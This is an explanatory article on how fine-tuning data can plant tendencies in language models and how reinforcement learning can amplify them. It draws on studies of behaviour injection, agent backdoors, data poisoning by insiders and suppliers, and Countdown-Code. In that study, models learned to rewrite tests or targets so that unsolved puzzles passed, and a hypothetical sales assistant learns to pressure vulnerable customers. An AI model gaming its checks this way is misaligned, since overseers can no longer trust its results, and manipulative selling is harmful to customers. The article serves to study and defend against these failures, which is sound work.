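# How fine-tuning can plant harmful tendencies in a language model and reinforcement learning can strengthen them

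## The two training steps and where harm could enter

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing, training it only to predict the next token. The pretrained model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further in a phase called post-training, much of which uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to classify the whole field, according to whether the text a model learns from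 came from an outside source or from the model itself.

Both methods work for bad behaviour as well as good. The fine-tuning procedure that teaches a model to show its working in arithmetic could also teach it to flatter, cheat on tests or treat one group of people worse than another, and reinforcement learning could then make that habit far more frequent. Someone might do this on purpose, or it might happen because nobody looked closely at the examples or at what the score rewarded.

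A hypothetical phone company wants a model to answer its customers. It starts from a pretrained model and 3,000 example conversations. In thirty of these, the assistant talks a customer into a more expensive plan than the customer's usage requires. The share of such examples, here one percent, is called the contamination ratio. After SFT on the conversations, the company runs RL, in which the model gets one point if the customer upgrades and zero otherwise.

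### Learning from example answers

For any prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each calculated given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model, called weights, to make the example answers more probable. The training objective doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, so SFT trains the model on the thirty pushy conversations in the same way as on the other 2,970.

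People write some of the fine-tuning examples, but that is slow and expensive, so developers often use data augmentation. They rewrite or add examples, usually with another model's help, until the set shows the behaviour they want. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) used this method to prepare models for RL and briefly warned that someone could misuse it to inject unsafe behaviour. The pushy conversations in the phone company's data could also have arisen without sabotage. Perhaps the original transcripts were curt, and an employee told a second model to make the assistant warmer and more forthcoming about offers.

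In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes the answers that a "student" model learns to imitate. This is ordinary commercial practice. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, used data from other developers' open models to train its first model, Inkling, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). According to technical notes by Raschka, who writes about model architectures, SFT on the teachers' synthetic data came first, and most of the remaining post-training compute then went into RL, with more than 30 million attempts by the model. So Inkling went through the same two steps as the phone company's model. A student can copy any habits that show in its teacher's answers, and the student's developer may know little about how the teacher acquired them.

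### Learning from rewards

*TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of RL into four stages. First, the model produces several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. Second, a scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called the reward. Third, the training program computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than a baseline. Fourth, the program adjusts the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

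Methods differ mainly in the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes it from the group of rollouts itself. If rollout *i* has reward *R_i*, and the group has mean reward *M* and standard deviation *S*, then

advantage of rollout *i* = (*R_i* − *M*) / *S*

AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock trains its customers' models this way. Suppose the phone company's model writes eight replies to one customer and only one wins an upgrade. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful reply gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare success. If no reply wins an upgrade, all eight rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

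GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. When a conversation ends in an upgrade, the polite greeting and the misleading remark about the cheap plan's coverage get equal credit, regardless of which one persuaded the customer.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reinforcement learning objective as reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The penalty keeps the language fluent and discourages some kinds of cheating. It does little against a habit learned during SFT, because the reference model has the habit too.

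The score in the phone company's training is a proxy reward. A true reward would measure what the company presumably wants, which is customers on plans that suit them. The model gets a point for an upgrade whether the customer needed more data or merely gave in, so the proxy rewards honest and pushy selling alike. A model can also find its own tactics for raising such a score. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a seller and rewarded it for the seller's surplus. General-purpose models, some with more than a trillion parameters, tended to agree early and close more deals. The trained seller probed what buyers would pay, steered products to the buyers who valued them most, and extracted more surplus, although the reward did not directly encode that matching tactic. Matching products to eager buyers is fair commerce and not a harm, but the result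 means that a developer may not be able to predict a model's tactics from the reward rule.

### Planting and amplification

Planting means giving a model a tendency through training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Amplification means that later training makes a model show an existing tendency more often. Amplification depends on planting because reinforcement learning (RL) can only score what the model produces. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports a prominent view that RL mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, and that it concentrates the model's output around patterns from earlier training.

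Clay and colleagues tested the dependence directly, using a harmless target. They used SFT to plant a film quotation in several small Qwen models. The quotation appeared in 20% of the training samples, and the rest contained other film lines. They then ran RL on these models, and on models without the planted quotation, with a reward for producing the quotation exactly. The percentages are the chance that a model produces the quotation, measured over 10,000 samples.

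| Model | Planted, before RL | Planted, after RL | Not planted, before RL | Not planted, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

The top row is a clear case of planting and amplification. RL raised the planted model's rate from 42.8% to 100% but had no effect on the same model without planting. The second row is less clear because Qwen2-7B produced the quotation about once in thirty tries even without planting, and planting made no difference to its final rate. Sales talk is common in pretraining text, so the phone company might get a pushy assistant from RL alone, even if all 3,000 examples were spotless. To find out whether the thirty conversations were responsible, the company would need a second training run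 without them.

This experiment is also about as favourable to amplification as one could design, because it rewarded the exact sentence that SFT had planted. In most realistic cases, the rewarded behaviour and the planted behaviour would only partly overlap.

RL can build up a behaviour that was almost absent, provided the score gives partial credit for steps towards it. When Clay and colleagues rewarded the unplanted Qwen3-1.7B for coming close to the quotation, its success rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, an unplanted model went from 3.92% to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps, against 10.2% when only the final answer counted. A phone company would be giving this kind of partial credit if it awarded a tenth of a point for mentioning the more expensive plan and another tenth for quoting its price.

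Commercial guidance reflects the same dependence. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through this kind of training. AWS advises customers whose rewards stay at zero to use SFT first. The standard way to train a useful skill is therefore to introduce it with SFT and then strengthen it with reinforcement learning.

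These methods are dual use because the same procedure serves helpful and harmful ends, so removing it to prevent harm would also remove its benefits. Feng and colleagues, for example, treat RL as a tool attackers can use to remove a model's safeguards, but their own defence against hostile RL is also a form of RL. They also note that OpenAI used RL on its own open model, gpt-oss, to find out how harmful the model could become.

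### Strengthened, unchanged or trained away

RL strengthens a planted tendency when the rollouts that show it score above their group's average. This can happen even when the reward isn't aimed at the tendency. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on a narrow set of problems with random rewards, and its mathematics improved. Their explanation is that the model's most common answers receive most of the rewards because they appear most often among the rollouts.

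A harmful tendency can also survive RL unchanged, as one would expect when it seldom appears in the rollouts or makes no difference to the score. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, in models that carry out tasks with software tools. GRPO with a reward for completing the task made the models better at their tasks but left the backdoor in place. The equivalent for the phone company would be an assistant that pushes the more expensive plan only on customers who mention a new baby, and that is trained by RL on conversations where no customer mentions one.

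RL can also train the tendency away, when rollouts that show it score below average. If the phone company had deducted a point for every upgrade that the customer cancelled within a month, the thirty conversations might have had no lasting effect. It is less clear how far such a correction would extend beyond the prompts used in training. When Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to another model, OLMo 3, on a hundred mathematics prompts, its score on a test of school arithmetic fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%. The loss was mostly in the kind of task the model was trained on. If tendencies are lost in the same way as abilities, RL on billing questions could stop the assistant from being pushy about bills without making it less pushy on other topics.

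### Who could do it, and at which step

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of adversary by what they can access: outsiders who post poisoned text or distribute altered models, a malicious insider, and a malicious developer. A slightly different list is more useful for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it has to include people who mean no harm.

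| Party | Example answers (SFT) | Rewards (RL) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider at the developer | Can add or alter examples | Can alter prompts or scoring code |
| Supplier of data | Provides some of the examples | Only if it also provides prompts, preference data or practice environments |
| Supplier of a model checkpoint (a saved set of weights) | Acts earlier: the tendency is already in the weights | No access |
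| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Chooses the examples | Chooses the prompts and often the scoring rule |
| Someone who downloads open weights | Full control | Full control |
| Developer who makes a mistake | Full control | Full control |

An insider has more access than any other attacker who must hide, but still has to get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and tests before release. Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who slips in data that makes a model write insecure code more often. If the whole organisation is malicious, those controls offer no protection. Even if the developer publishes its weights, data and code, outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published data produced the published model, because a second training run on the same data will not reproduce the same weights.

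An attacker who supplies data or a model to the developer needs less access. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could become one of them. Someone who supplies a checkpoint needs no access to the developer's data, as long as the developer builds on the checkpoint's weights. Boisvert and colleagues add an attacker who supplies nothing but controls a web page or tool that a teacher model uses while it collects examples. Instructions hidden there can make the teacher act badly, and its bad actions then enter the student's training set.

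How much of the training a customer controls depends on the service. OpenAI let customers define the grader that scores each answer, after an automated screen of their training files. It is now closing this service. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Other companies have expanded access. Amazon extended its RL service to open-weight GPT-OSS and Qwen models, according to an AWS announcement of February 17, 2026, and lets customers write their own reward function. Tinker, the fine-tuning service of Thinking Machines, has been generally available since December 12, 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. According to VentureBeat, it gives customers control over the data, the training loop and the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises.

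Anyone with enough computing power can download open weights, alter the model without using a fine-tuning service, and share it under the original's name. People who download the altered model can detect the swap by comparing the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the original's, but Zingg and colleagues point out that some people don't know about this check or don't routinely do it.

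The last row of the table probably describes the phone company. A manager chose upgrades as the score because they are easy to count. A mistake like this can spread harm as widely as a malicious developer could, but it leaves more evidence because nobody is hiding anything.

### Three places to step in

People could intervene before SFT, during RL, or after training. Curation before SFT means checking the examples and their sources, by hand or with programs, and removing or correcting the bad ones. At the phone company, this would mean finding the thirty bad conversations among 3,000. Oversight during RL means reading rollouts as well as watching the average score, and comparing the proxy reward with something closer to the true one, such as whether the customers who upgraded ever used the extra data. An audit after training examines the model, or the record of its training, for tendencies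 that nobody has reported. At the phone company, an auditor might pose as a pensioner who makes two calls a week and see which plan the assistant recommends. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends a similar combination of curating data and testing during training, along with monitoring the model in use and limiting what it is authorized to do.

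A developer can act at all three of these places, but not everyone can. A company that builds on someone else's checkpoint can curate its own examples but has no control over the ones used to train the weights it downloaded. When a person retrains open weights at home, that person controls both curation and oversight. Other people can only audit the result, if they ever get to see it, and rely on whatever protection the original developer built into the weights before release.

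## Behaviour injection: a method whose authors warned of misuse

The same reinforcement learning (RL) improves some models enormously and others hardly at all. Cen and colleagues suspected that much of the difference came from the habits a model had before RL began. To test this, they rewrote SFT data so that the worked solutions showed certain reasoning habits, trained models on it, and then ran RL. They call the method behaviour injection, and their own version BRIDGE. They deliberately planted habits for RL to amplify, but chose habits that are good practice in mathematics.

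### The experiment

The main test was iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems about things like the number of backpacks in a classroom. Each quantity depends on others, so a solver has to calculate them in an order that respects those dependencies. The training problems took 15 to 20 arithmetic operations to solve. The program that generates the problems records the dependencies, and Cen and colleagues used this record to insert habits into the solutions automatically.

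They inserted three habits:

- Subgoal computation means doing one operation at a time and writing down each intermediate result.
- Information analysis means gathering the relevant facts before calculating.
- Reflection means starting on a quantity that cannot be solved yet, noticing the problem and going back.

Every step included subgoal computation, and the other two habits were added with a probability of 10%. The plain and injected training sets each had 2,000 solutions. After SFT, all models of the same size and family received the same GRPO training, in which the reward was essentially one point for a correct final answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

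| Test and model | Plain, before RL | Plain, after RL | Injected, before RL | Injected, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, Qwen 1.5B | 40.2 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 91.4 |
| iGSM, Qwen 3B | 38.0 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 89.6 |
| iGSM, Llama 1B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 40.4 | 64.6 |
| PromptBench, Qwen 1.5B | 13.6 | 37.8 | 2.2 | 55.2 |
| PromptBench, Llama 1B | 12.6 | 27.8 | 6.0 | 47.6 |

In the top row, the two models were less than five points apart after SFT and 45 points apart after RL. Cen and colleagues also tried shuffling the facts in each question to get 8,000 examples, but with this larger dataset the smaller Qwen model reached only 60.4%. Injection also helped on harder problems with 25 operations, where the injected model rose from 34.2% to 83.0% and the plain one from 29.0% to 36.4%.

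Any one of the three habits increased the smaller Qwen model's gain from RL. But in the Llama model, a single habit added little during RL, and only the combination produced a large gain.

Cen and colleagues also varied how often they inserted reflection and analysis. Any amount was better than none, but the exact amount made little difference, apparently because RL adjusts how often a model uses a habit once the model has it. If harmful habits behave the same way, a developer who finds and removes half of the bad examples may gain very little. But every step still included subgoal computation, so the test doesn't establish how rare a habit can be in the data and still be learned.

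Cen and colleagues warn at the end of their conclusion that "unsafe behavior injection can lead to harmful consequences". They injected only useful habits, so the harmful version is an inference from their results. The inference is reasonable because neither SFT nor GRPO checks whether a habit is good. But the models were rewarded for correct answers, which the useful habits helped them reach. A harmful habit gets that kind of help only if the reward happens to favour it, as the phone company's does. The models were also small, with at most about three billion parameters, and they were solving puzzles. Other experiments test the inference directly, including Countdown-Code, in which about one percent of the SFT examples contained cheating.

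### A test between the two steps can mislead

PromptBench, the other test in the table, consists of arithmetic puzzles about quantities with meaningless names. After SFT, the injected Qwen model solved 2.2% of them, against 13.6% for the plain model, possibly because it had picked up the detours in the injected solutions but had not yet learned to recover from them. After RL, it solved 55.2%, against 37.8% for the plain model. Anyone who had chosen between the models by their scores after SFT would therefore have kept the one that did worse after RL.

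Other studies have found similar cases. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and compared their mathematics scores before and after RL. In one group of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Training for longer on the same examples, or only on short ones, often raised the score after SFT but lowered the score after RL. Kang and colleagues add that companies often give SFT and RL to separate teams with separate targets, which makes it hard to trace a bad result to the step that caused it. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that work at a computer's command line. Two SFT sets of about 13,600 recordings each led to similar scores before RL, but the models trained on the more varied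 set scored much higher after it.

These results all concern skills that developers want, but a safety test between fine-tuning and RL has the same weakness. A model that misbehaves once in two hundred attempts will usually pass a short test, and RL might then make the misbehaviour common.

Kang and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts is a better predictor. It works because GRPO can learn from a problem as soon as one rollout succeeds. An equivalent safety test would give the model the same prompt many times and record whether the bad behaviour ever appears. At the phone company, a tester would look for a single pushy reply among several hundred, as well as calculating the average.

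A long test can miss a behaviour that RL can still strengthen. In *Primitives and Paths*, small models learned two operations on five-digit strings, and RL then rewarded them for chaining the operations correctly. Before RL, a Gemma model failed all 9,600 attempts on 150 test problems. After RL, it solved 47.6% of the problems on a single attempt. Two Qwen models that had been trained the same way, and had also failed every attempt, did not improve at all. Gemma improved because, according to its training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which was enough for RL to build on. The test problems were of the same kind but happened not to bring out the behaviour.

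Testing one part of a behaviour separately can also mislead. Some models in the same experiments learned one of the operations only from examples that combined it with the other. They used it correctly in some complete solutions but failed almost every question about that operation alone. By analogy, an assistant might answer direct questions about sales ethics perfectly and still be pushy during a long conversation about a bill.

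### How RL amplifies a habit

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only pushy replies win an upgrade for the phone company. GRPO collects a group of replies to one customer, and a share α of them earn the point. The group's mean reward is α and its standard deviation is √(α(1−α)), so the advantages are

advantage of a pushy reply = √((1−α)/α)

advantage of any other reply = −√(α/(1−α))

The rarer the success, the larger its advantage, but there are also fewer successes to reinforce. Cen and colleagues work out the combined effect by adding up the whole group:

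update = √(α(1−α)) × (average push towards rewarded replies − average push towards the others)

A push towards a reply is the change in the weights that raises the reply's probability fastest. The factor in front determines how much the model can learn from the group. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the replies earn the point, falls to 0.33 when one in eight does, and is zero when all or none do.

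Because of that zero, RL cannot reward a behaviour that never appears in the rollouts, however many points the scoring rule would give it. If an assistant is pushy in 1% of its replies, about 92% of groups of eight contain no pushy reply. The remaining 8% are enough for RL to start strengthening the habit. As the habit becomes more common, more groups contain it and the factor increases, so growth speeds up until the habit appears in about half the replies. If a habit appears once in a million replies, only one group in 125,000 would contain an example, and many training runs would end before producing such a group.

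The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues fits this account. The Qwen2-7B model in which the quotation had not been planted seldom produced it at first, made no visible progress for 40 training steps, and then learned it. Clay and colleagues also trained some models before RL to avoid the quotation, until they almost never produced it, and an all-or-nothing reward did not bring it back. This is encouraging for developers who want to remove a habit before RL, as long as the reward gives no partial credit.

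The factor √(α(1−α)) concerns only the prompt the model is training on. Whether a habit spreads to other prompts depends on what Cen and colleagues call co-influence. This measures how much a weight change that makes one answer more likely also makes another answer more likely. They estimated co-influence for their models and found that the injected habits increased it, so each training step improved performance on other problems more.

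They also checked whether the factor alone could explain their results. They removed the training problems that a model always or never solved in eight attempts, leaving only those with a useful mix of successes and failures. This gave the plain model no advantage and made little difference to the injected one, so the injected habits must have done more than adjust the difficulty of the problems. For the phone company, co-influence would determine whether an assistant that learns to push expensive plans also starts pushing insurance and handsets.

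### The KL penalty and a formula for the final rate

The advantage calculation describes a single update. A separate formula estimates where a habit would end up if training ran to its best possible result. It depends on the penalty for straying from the reference model, which developers usually measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, take the answers that the trained model gives, find the logarithm of how much more likely each one is now than under the reference model, and average the results. Training then aims for the highest value of

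average reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the price of straying. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the best solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires the quantity reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

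new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) × a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived this form by 2007, and researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Now suppose that every pushy reply earns Δr more than every other reply. Dividing the probability of a pushy reply by the probability of any other kind removes the constant:

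odds after RL = odds before RL × exp(Δr/β)

The phone company's assistant starts out pushy 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. If pushiness gets one extra point of reward and β is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by exp(5), or about 148. They become roughly 1.5 to 1, so the assistant is now pushy about 60% of the time. The table gives the results for other starting rates and rewards at the same β.

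| Pushy replies before RL | Extra reward for pushiness (Δr) | Pushy replies after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1 | 60% |
| 1% | +0.4 | 6.9% |
| 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 1% | −1 | 0.007% |
| One in a million | +1 | 0.015% |

The second row is probably closer to a real sales assistant, because honest replies also win some upgrades. If pushy replies succeeded 60% of the time and honest ones 20%, Δr would be 0.4. In the fourth row, a penalised habit shrinks to about one reply in 15,000. It never reaches zero, because the product of two positive numbers is always positive. A later round of RL with a different reward could in principle build it up again.

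The formula is an idealisation, mainly because it assumes that training finds the best distribution over all answers, including those the model never produces. At β = 0.2 this assumption hardly matters, since the one-in-a-million habit remains negligible. But Cen and colleagues set β to 0.001. The multiplier is then exp(1000), a number with 435 digits, and under the formula even a one-in-a-million habit would appear in practically every answer. In an actual run the habit would almost certainly not spread, because the rollouts would contain too few examples of it, if any. When β is this small, the penalty restrains very little, and what training can strengthen is limited mainly by what the model happens to produce.

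GRPO strengthens a rewarded habit more than the formula predicts, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a version of the odds formula for GRPO with rewards of zero or one, in which Δr/β becomes 1/(β × standard deviation), apart from a small smoothing term. The standard deviation of such rewards is never more than 0.5, so the exponent at least doubles. At β = 0.2, a habit that starts at 1% and is the only behaviour rewarded would end up above 99% instead of at 60%. Mroueh also proves that the final success rate is always higher than the starting rate if the starting rate is above zero. Like the simpler formula, this proof uses exact probabilities, whereas real training estimates them from a handful of rollouts.

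The formula also implies that answers earning the same reward keep their original proportions, which is a simplification. If the assistant has two equally rewarded sales tactics and uses one twice as often as the other, it should still do so after RL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may be unable to represent the mixture the formula predicts, and that when β is small, training tends to collapse onto a few rewarded answers. One of the two tactics might then disappear even though it earns the same reward as the other.

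Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding pushiness towards one kind of customer can therefore change how the assistant treats everyone else. The formula is useful for seeing whether a habit will become more or less common and why its starting rate matters, but not for predicting a percentage.

### Which habits RL keeps

Cen and colleagues chose habits that they expected to be useful. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had started from an unexplained difference between two existing models. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B by RL on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models performed similarly poorly at first, but Qwen eventually solved about 60% of the games and Llama only about 30%. Before RL began,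 Qwen was already checking its results and abandoning failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either.

Gandhi and colleagues then taught Llama the missing habits, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions that showed four habits: verification, backtracking (giving up on a failing approach), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. After SFT on 1,000 such examples, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance under RL. Training on placeholder text of the same length did not help, so length alone did not cause the improvement. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) applies a similar method to models that search for information.

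The most surprising result came from data in which every solution was wrong. As long as the solutions showed the right habits, Llama did just as well after RL as it did with correct solutions. Checking final answers is an easy and common way to filter training examples, but whether the answers were correct made no difference to the outcome here. The thirty pushy conversations at the phone company could likewise pass a check for factual accuracy, since a salesperson can mislead a customer while quoting every price correctly.

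When Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on examples showing all four habits, RL increased backtracking and verification but suppressed setting subgoals and working backwards. Either suppressed habit survived when it was paired with backtracking alone. Whether RL keeps a planted habit therefore depends partly on the model's other habits, as well as on the reward. A developer who tests one suspicious habit in isolation may get a different result than the full training set would produce.

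In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this competition between whole styles of answering. They pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics data. Each source had a recognisable style, such as a particular form of computer code or ordinary prose, so they could count how often a model used each one. RL that rewarded correct answers to school arithmetic problems usually made one style crowd out the others within a single pass through the training problems.

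The style that had been most accurate before RL usually won, even if it was not the most common. In one model, a style that made up 28% of the answers overtook one that made up 62%. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of pretraining data in the more common style, that style won instead and overall accuracy fell. This happened even though the starting proportions were similar to those in the first model and the losing style was again more accurate at the start. The result also depended on model size. With the same data mixture, a 150-million-parameter model settled on code and a one-billion-parameter model settled on prose.

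These results are hard to reconcile with the odds formula, which predicts that correct answers in two styles should keep their original ratio because they earn the same reward. They look more like the collapse described in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. They also mean that a developer cannot reliably predict from a model's starting rates which of its habits RL will favour, and that a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one. A stronger KL penalty helped somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still gave some answers in another style, with little loss of accuracy.

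More recent work suggests that "amplification" is sometimes too simple a description. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small Qwen model two kinds of problem in an unfamiliar form of arithmetic. One kind required carrying out a series of operations, and the other required finding the number the series had started from. They also taught two strategies, working forwards and working backwards, each suited to one kind of problem. Some models learned a single strategy from their SFT data, and others learned both, with the strategy chosen at random for each example. The table gives the percentage of harder problems the models solved before and after RL.

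| Strategies in the SFT data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both, at random | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The models that knew both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to match the strategy to the problem, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. A slower process, strategy improvement, made the models better at carrying out a strategy they already had. It accounts for the gain in the top row, where the success rate on the problems that suit working backwards rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Strategy improvement required RL problems harder than the SFT examples. RL did not produce a new strategy in any case.

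Selection can look like amplification. When 90% of the RL problems suited working forwards, the models worked forwards in about 90% of their answers. They had learned where to use each strategy, but someone who looked only at that total would conclude that RL had strengthened one of them. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, however, one style usually became dominant across all problems. The results probably differ because all of Zhao and colleagues' training problems were school arithmetic, so one style could work for all of them, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed their problems so that neither strategy worked well on both kinds.

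Customers are more like the second set of problems, because a hard sell works on some of them and drives others away. If RL selects among habits as Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe, the phone company's assistant could learn to give straightforward advice to people who compare prices and to push the expensive plan on people who are confused or in a hurry. It might become only modestly pushier on average, but it would pressure the customers least able to resist in almost every conversation.

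## Countdown-Code: about one percent of cheating examples

Cen and colleagues planted only useful habits and warned about the harmful case without testing it. Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a harmful habit that they had not planted deliberately. They collected example answers from a stronger model, filtered them in the usual way, trained smaller models on the rest, and then ran RL. About one example in eighty showed cheating. After RL, one of the smaller models cheated on nearly every puzzle.

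The cheating was reward hacking: earning the proxy reward without doing the task. The term covers anything from a program that fakes its test results to a sales assistant that sells upgrades to people who don't need them. It doesn't imply that the model breaks into anything or intends to deceive anyone.

### Two scores for one puzzle

The task builds on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. Here, a model must use each given number exactly once to reach the target. Khan and colleagues turned each puzzle into a small programming job with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer. The other contains a test that checks whether the answer uses the right numbers and reaches the target. The model fills in the blank and returns both files, and a program runs the test.

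In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target is 57. An honest solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. Because the model returns both files, it can also pass without solving the puzzle, either by replacing the test with one that accepts any answer or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

This makes the two rewards easy to define:

- proxy reward = 1 if the returned files pass the returned test, and 0 otherwise
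- true reward = 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle under the original rules, and 0 otherwise

RL used only the proxy reward. Khan and colleagues calculated the true reward separately and counted an answer as a cheat when its proxy reward was 1 and its true reward was 0. In most studies of reward hacking, researchers can only estimate the true reward because calculating it is impractical or impossible. Here the calculation takes a line of arithmetic, so Khan and colleagues could count the cheats exactly.

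### How the cheating got past the filter

Khan and colleagues gave the puzzles to a frontier model, the teacher, and kept the answers that passed the test. This is outcome filtering, which *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calls the most common rule for selecting examples for coding agents, although many developers add fixed rules and a language model's judgement of quality. Nobody had asked the teacher to cheat, but it sometimes tampered with the files, and these answers passed the filter just as correct ones did. Of the roughly 15,600 answers kept, about 1.2%, fewer than 200, were cheats.

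The filter failed because it applied the proxy reward, which removes honest failures and keeps successful cheats. Filtering this way can raise the contamination ratio. Suppose the phone company started with 10,000 conversations, of which 100 were pushy, and kept only those that ended in an upgrade. If 60% of pushy conversations and 20% of honest ones succeed, then 60 pushy and 1,980 honest conversations remain, and the contamination ratio rises from 1% to 2.9%.

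Cheats that pass can also hide faults in the tasks themselves. *No Second Run* (2026) describes this problem in automatically generated programming tasks, some of which have broken tests or instructions. Developers would normally discard a task that no attempt solves, but a single successful cheat makes a task look solvable even when no honest answer can pass. To catch this, the paper's pipeline has AI agents scan the recording of each attempt for steps that bypass the task, then sends suspicious cases to people or generates the task again.

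### With and without the examples

Khan and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. They trained some with RL alone and others with SFT on the teacher's answers followed by RL.

RL alone made some models cheat. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, found a way to pass the test without solving the puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B did not cheat under RL alone, but after SFT on the contaminated examples and then the same RL, it cheated over 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B did not take up cheating, and its size can't be the whole reason, since Qwen3-8B did.

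SFT also changed other things about the model, such as how it lays out its reasoning, so this comparison doesn't prove that the cheating examples were responsible. To isolate their effect, Khan and colleagues removed every cheating example, repeated the SFT and then ran identical RL. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end. Including fewer than 200 cheating examples in the SFT had left the same model solving almost none honestly.

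It may seem odd that a model able to solve most puzzles would stop trying. But a successful cheat earns the point every time, whereas an honest attempt earns it only when it works. If honest attempts succeed with probability *q*, the extra reward for cheating (the Δr in the odds formula) is

Δr = 1 − *q*

This is above zero unless the model solves every puzzle, so RL keeps shifting answers towards the cheat once the model produces it often enough to learn from. When cheating set in, the true reward stopped rising in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

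*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers built known biases into the model that awarded the scores. In two settings, the trained model never exploited the bias, and the researchers suspect that the behaviour needed to exploit it was too rare for training to reinforce. But reinforcement learning can strengthen even very rare behaviour. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole in the grading. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, about one in 1,100. In every run without a countermeasure, the model learned to cheat within about a hundred training steps, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

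Planting the cheat through SFT therefore matters most for models that would otherwise find it too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. Qwen3-4B had no SFT in that experiment, so there was no fine-tuning data to clean up.

### How small a share is enough

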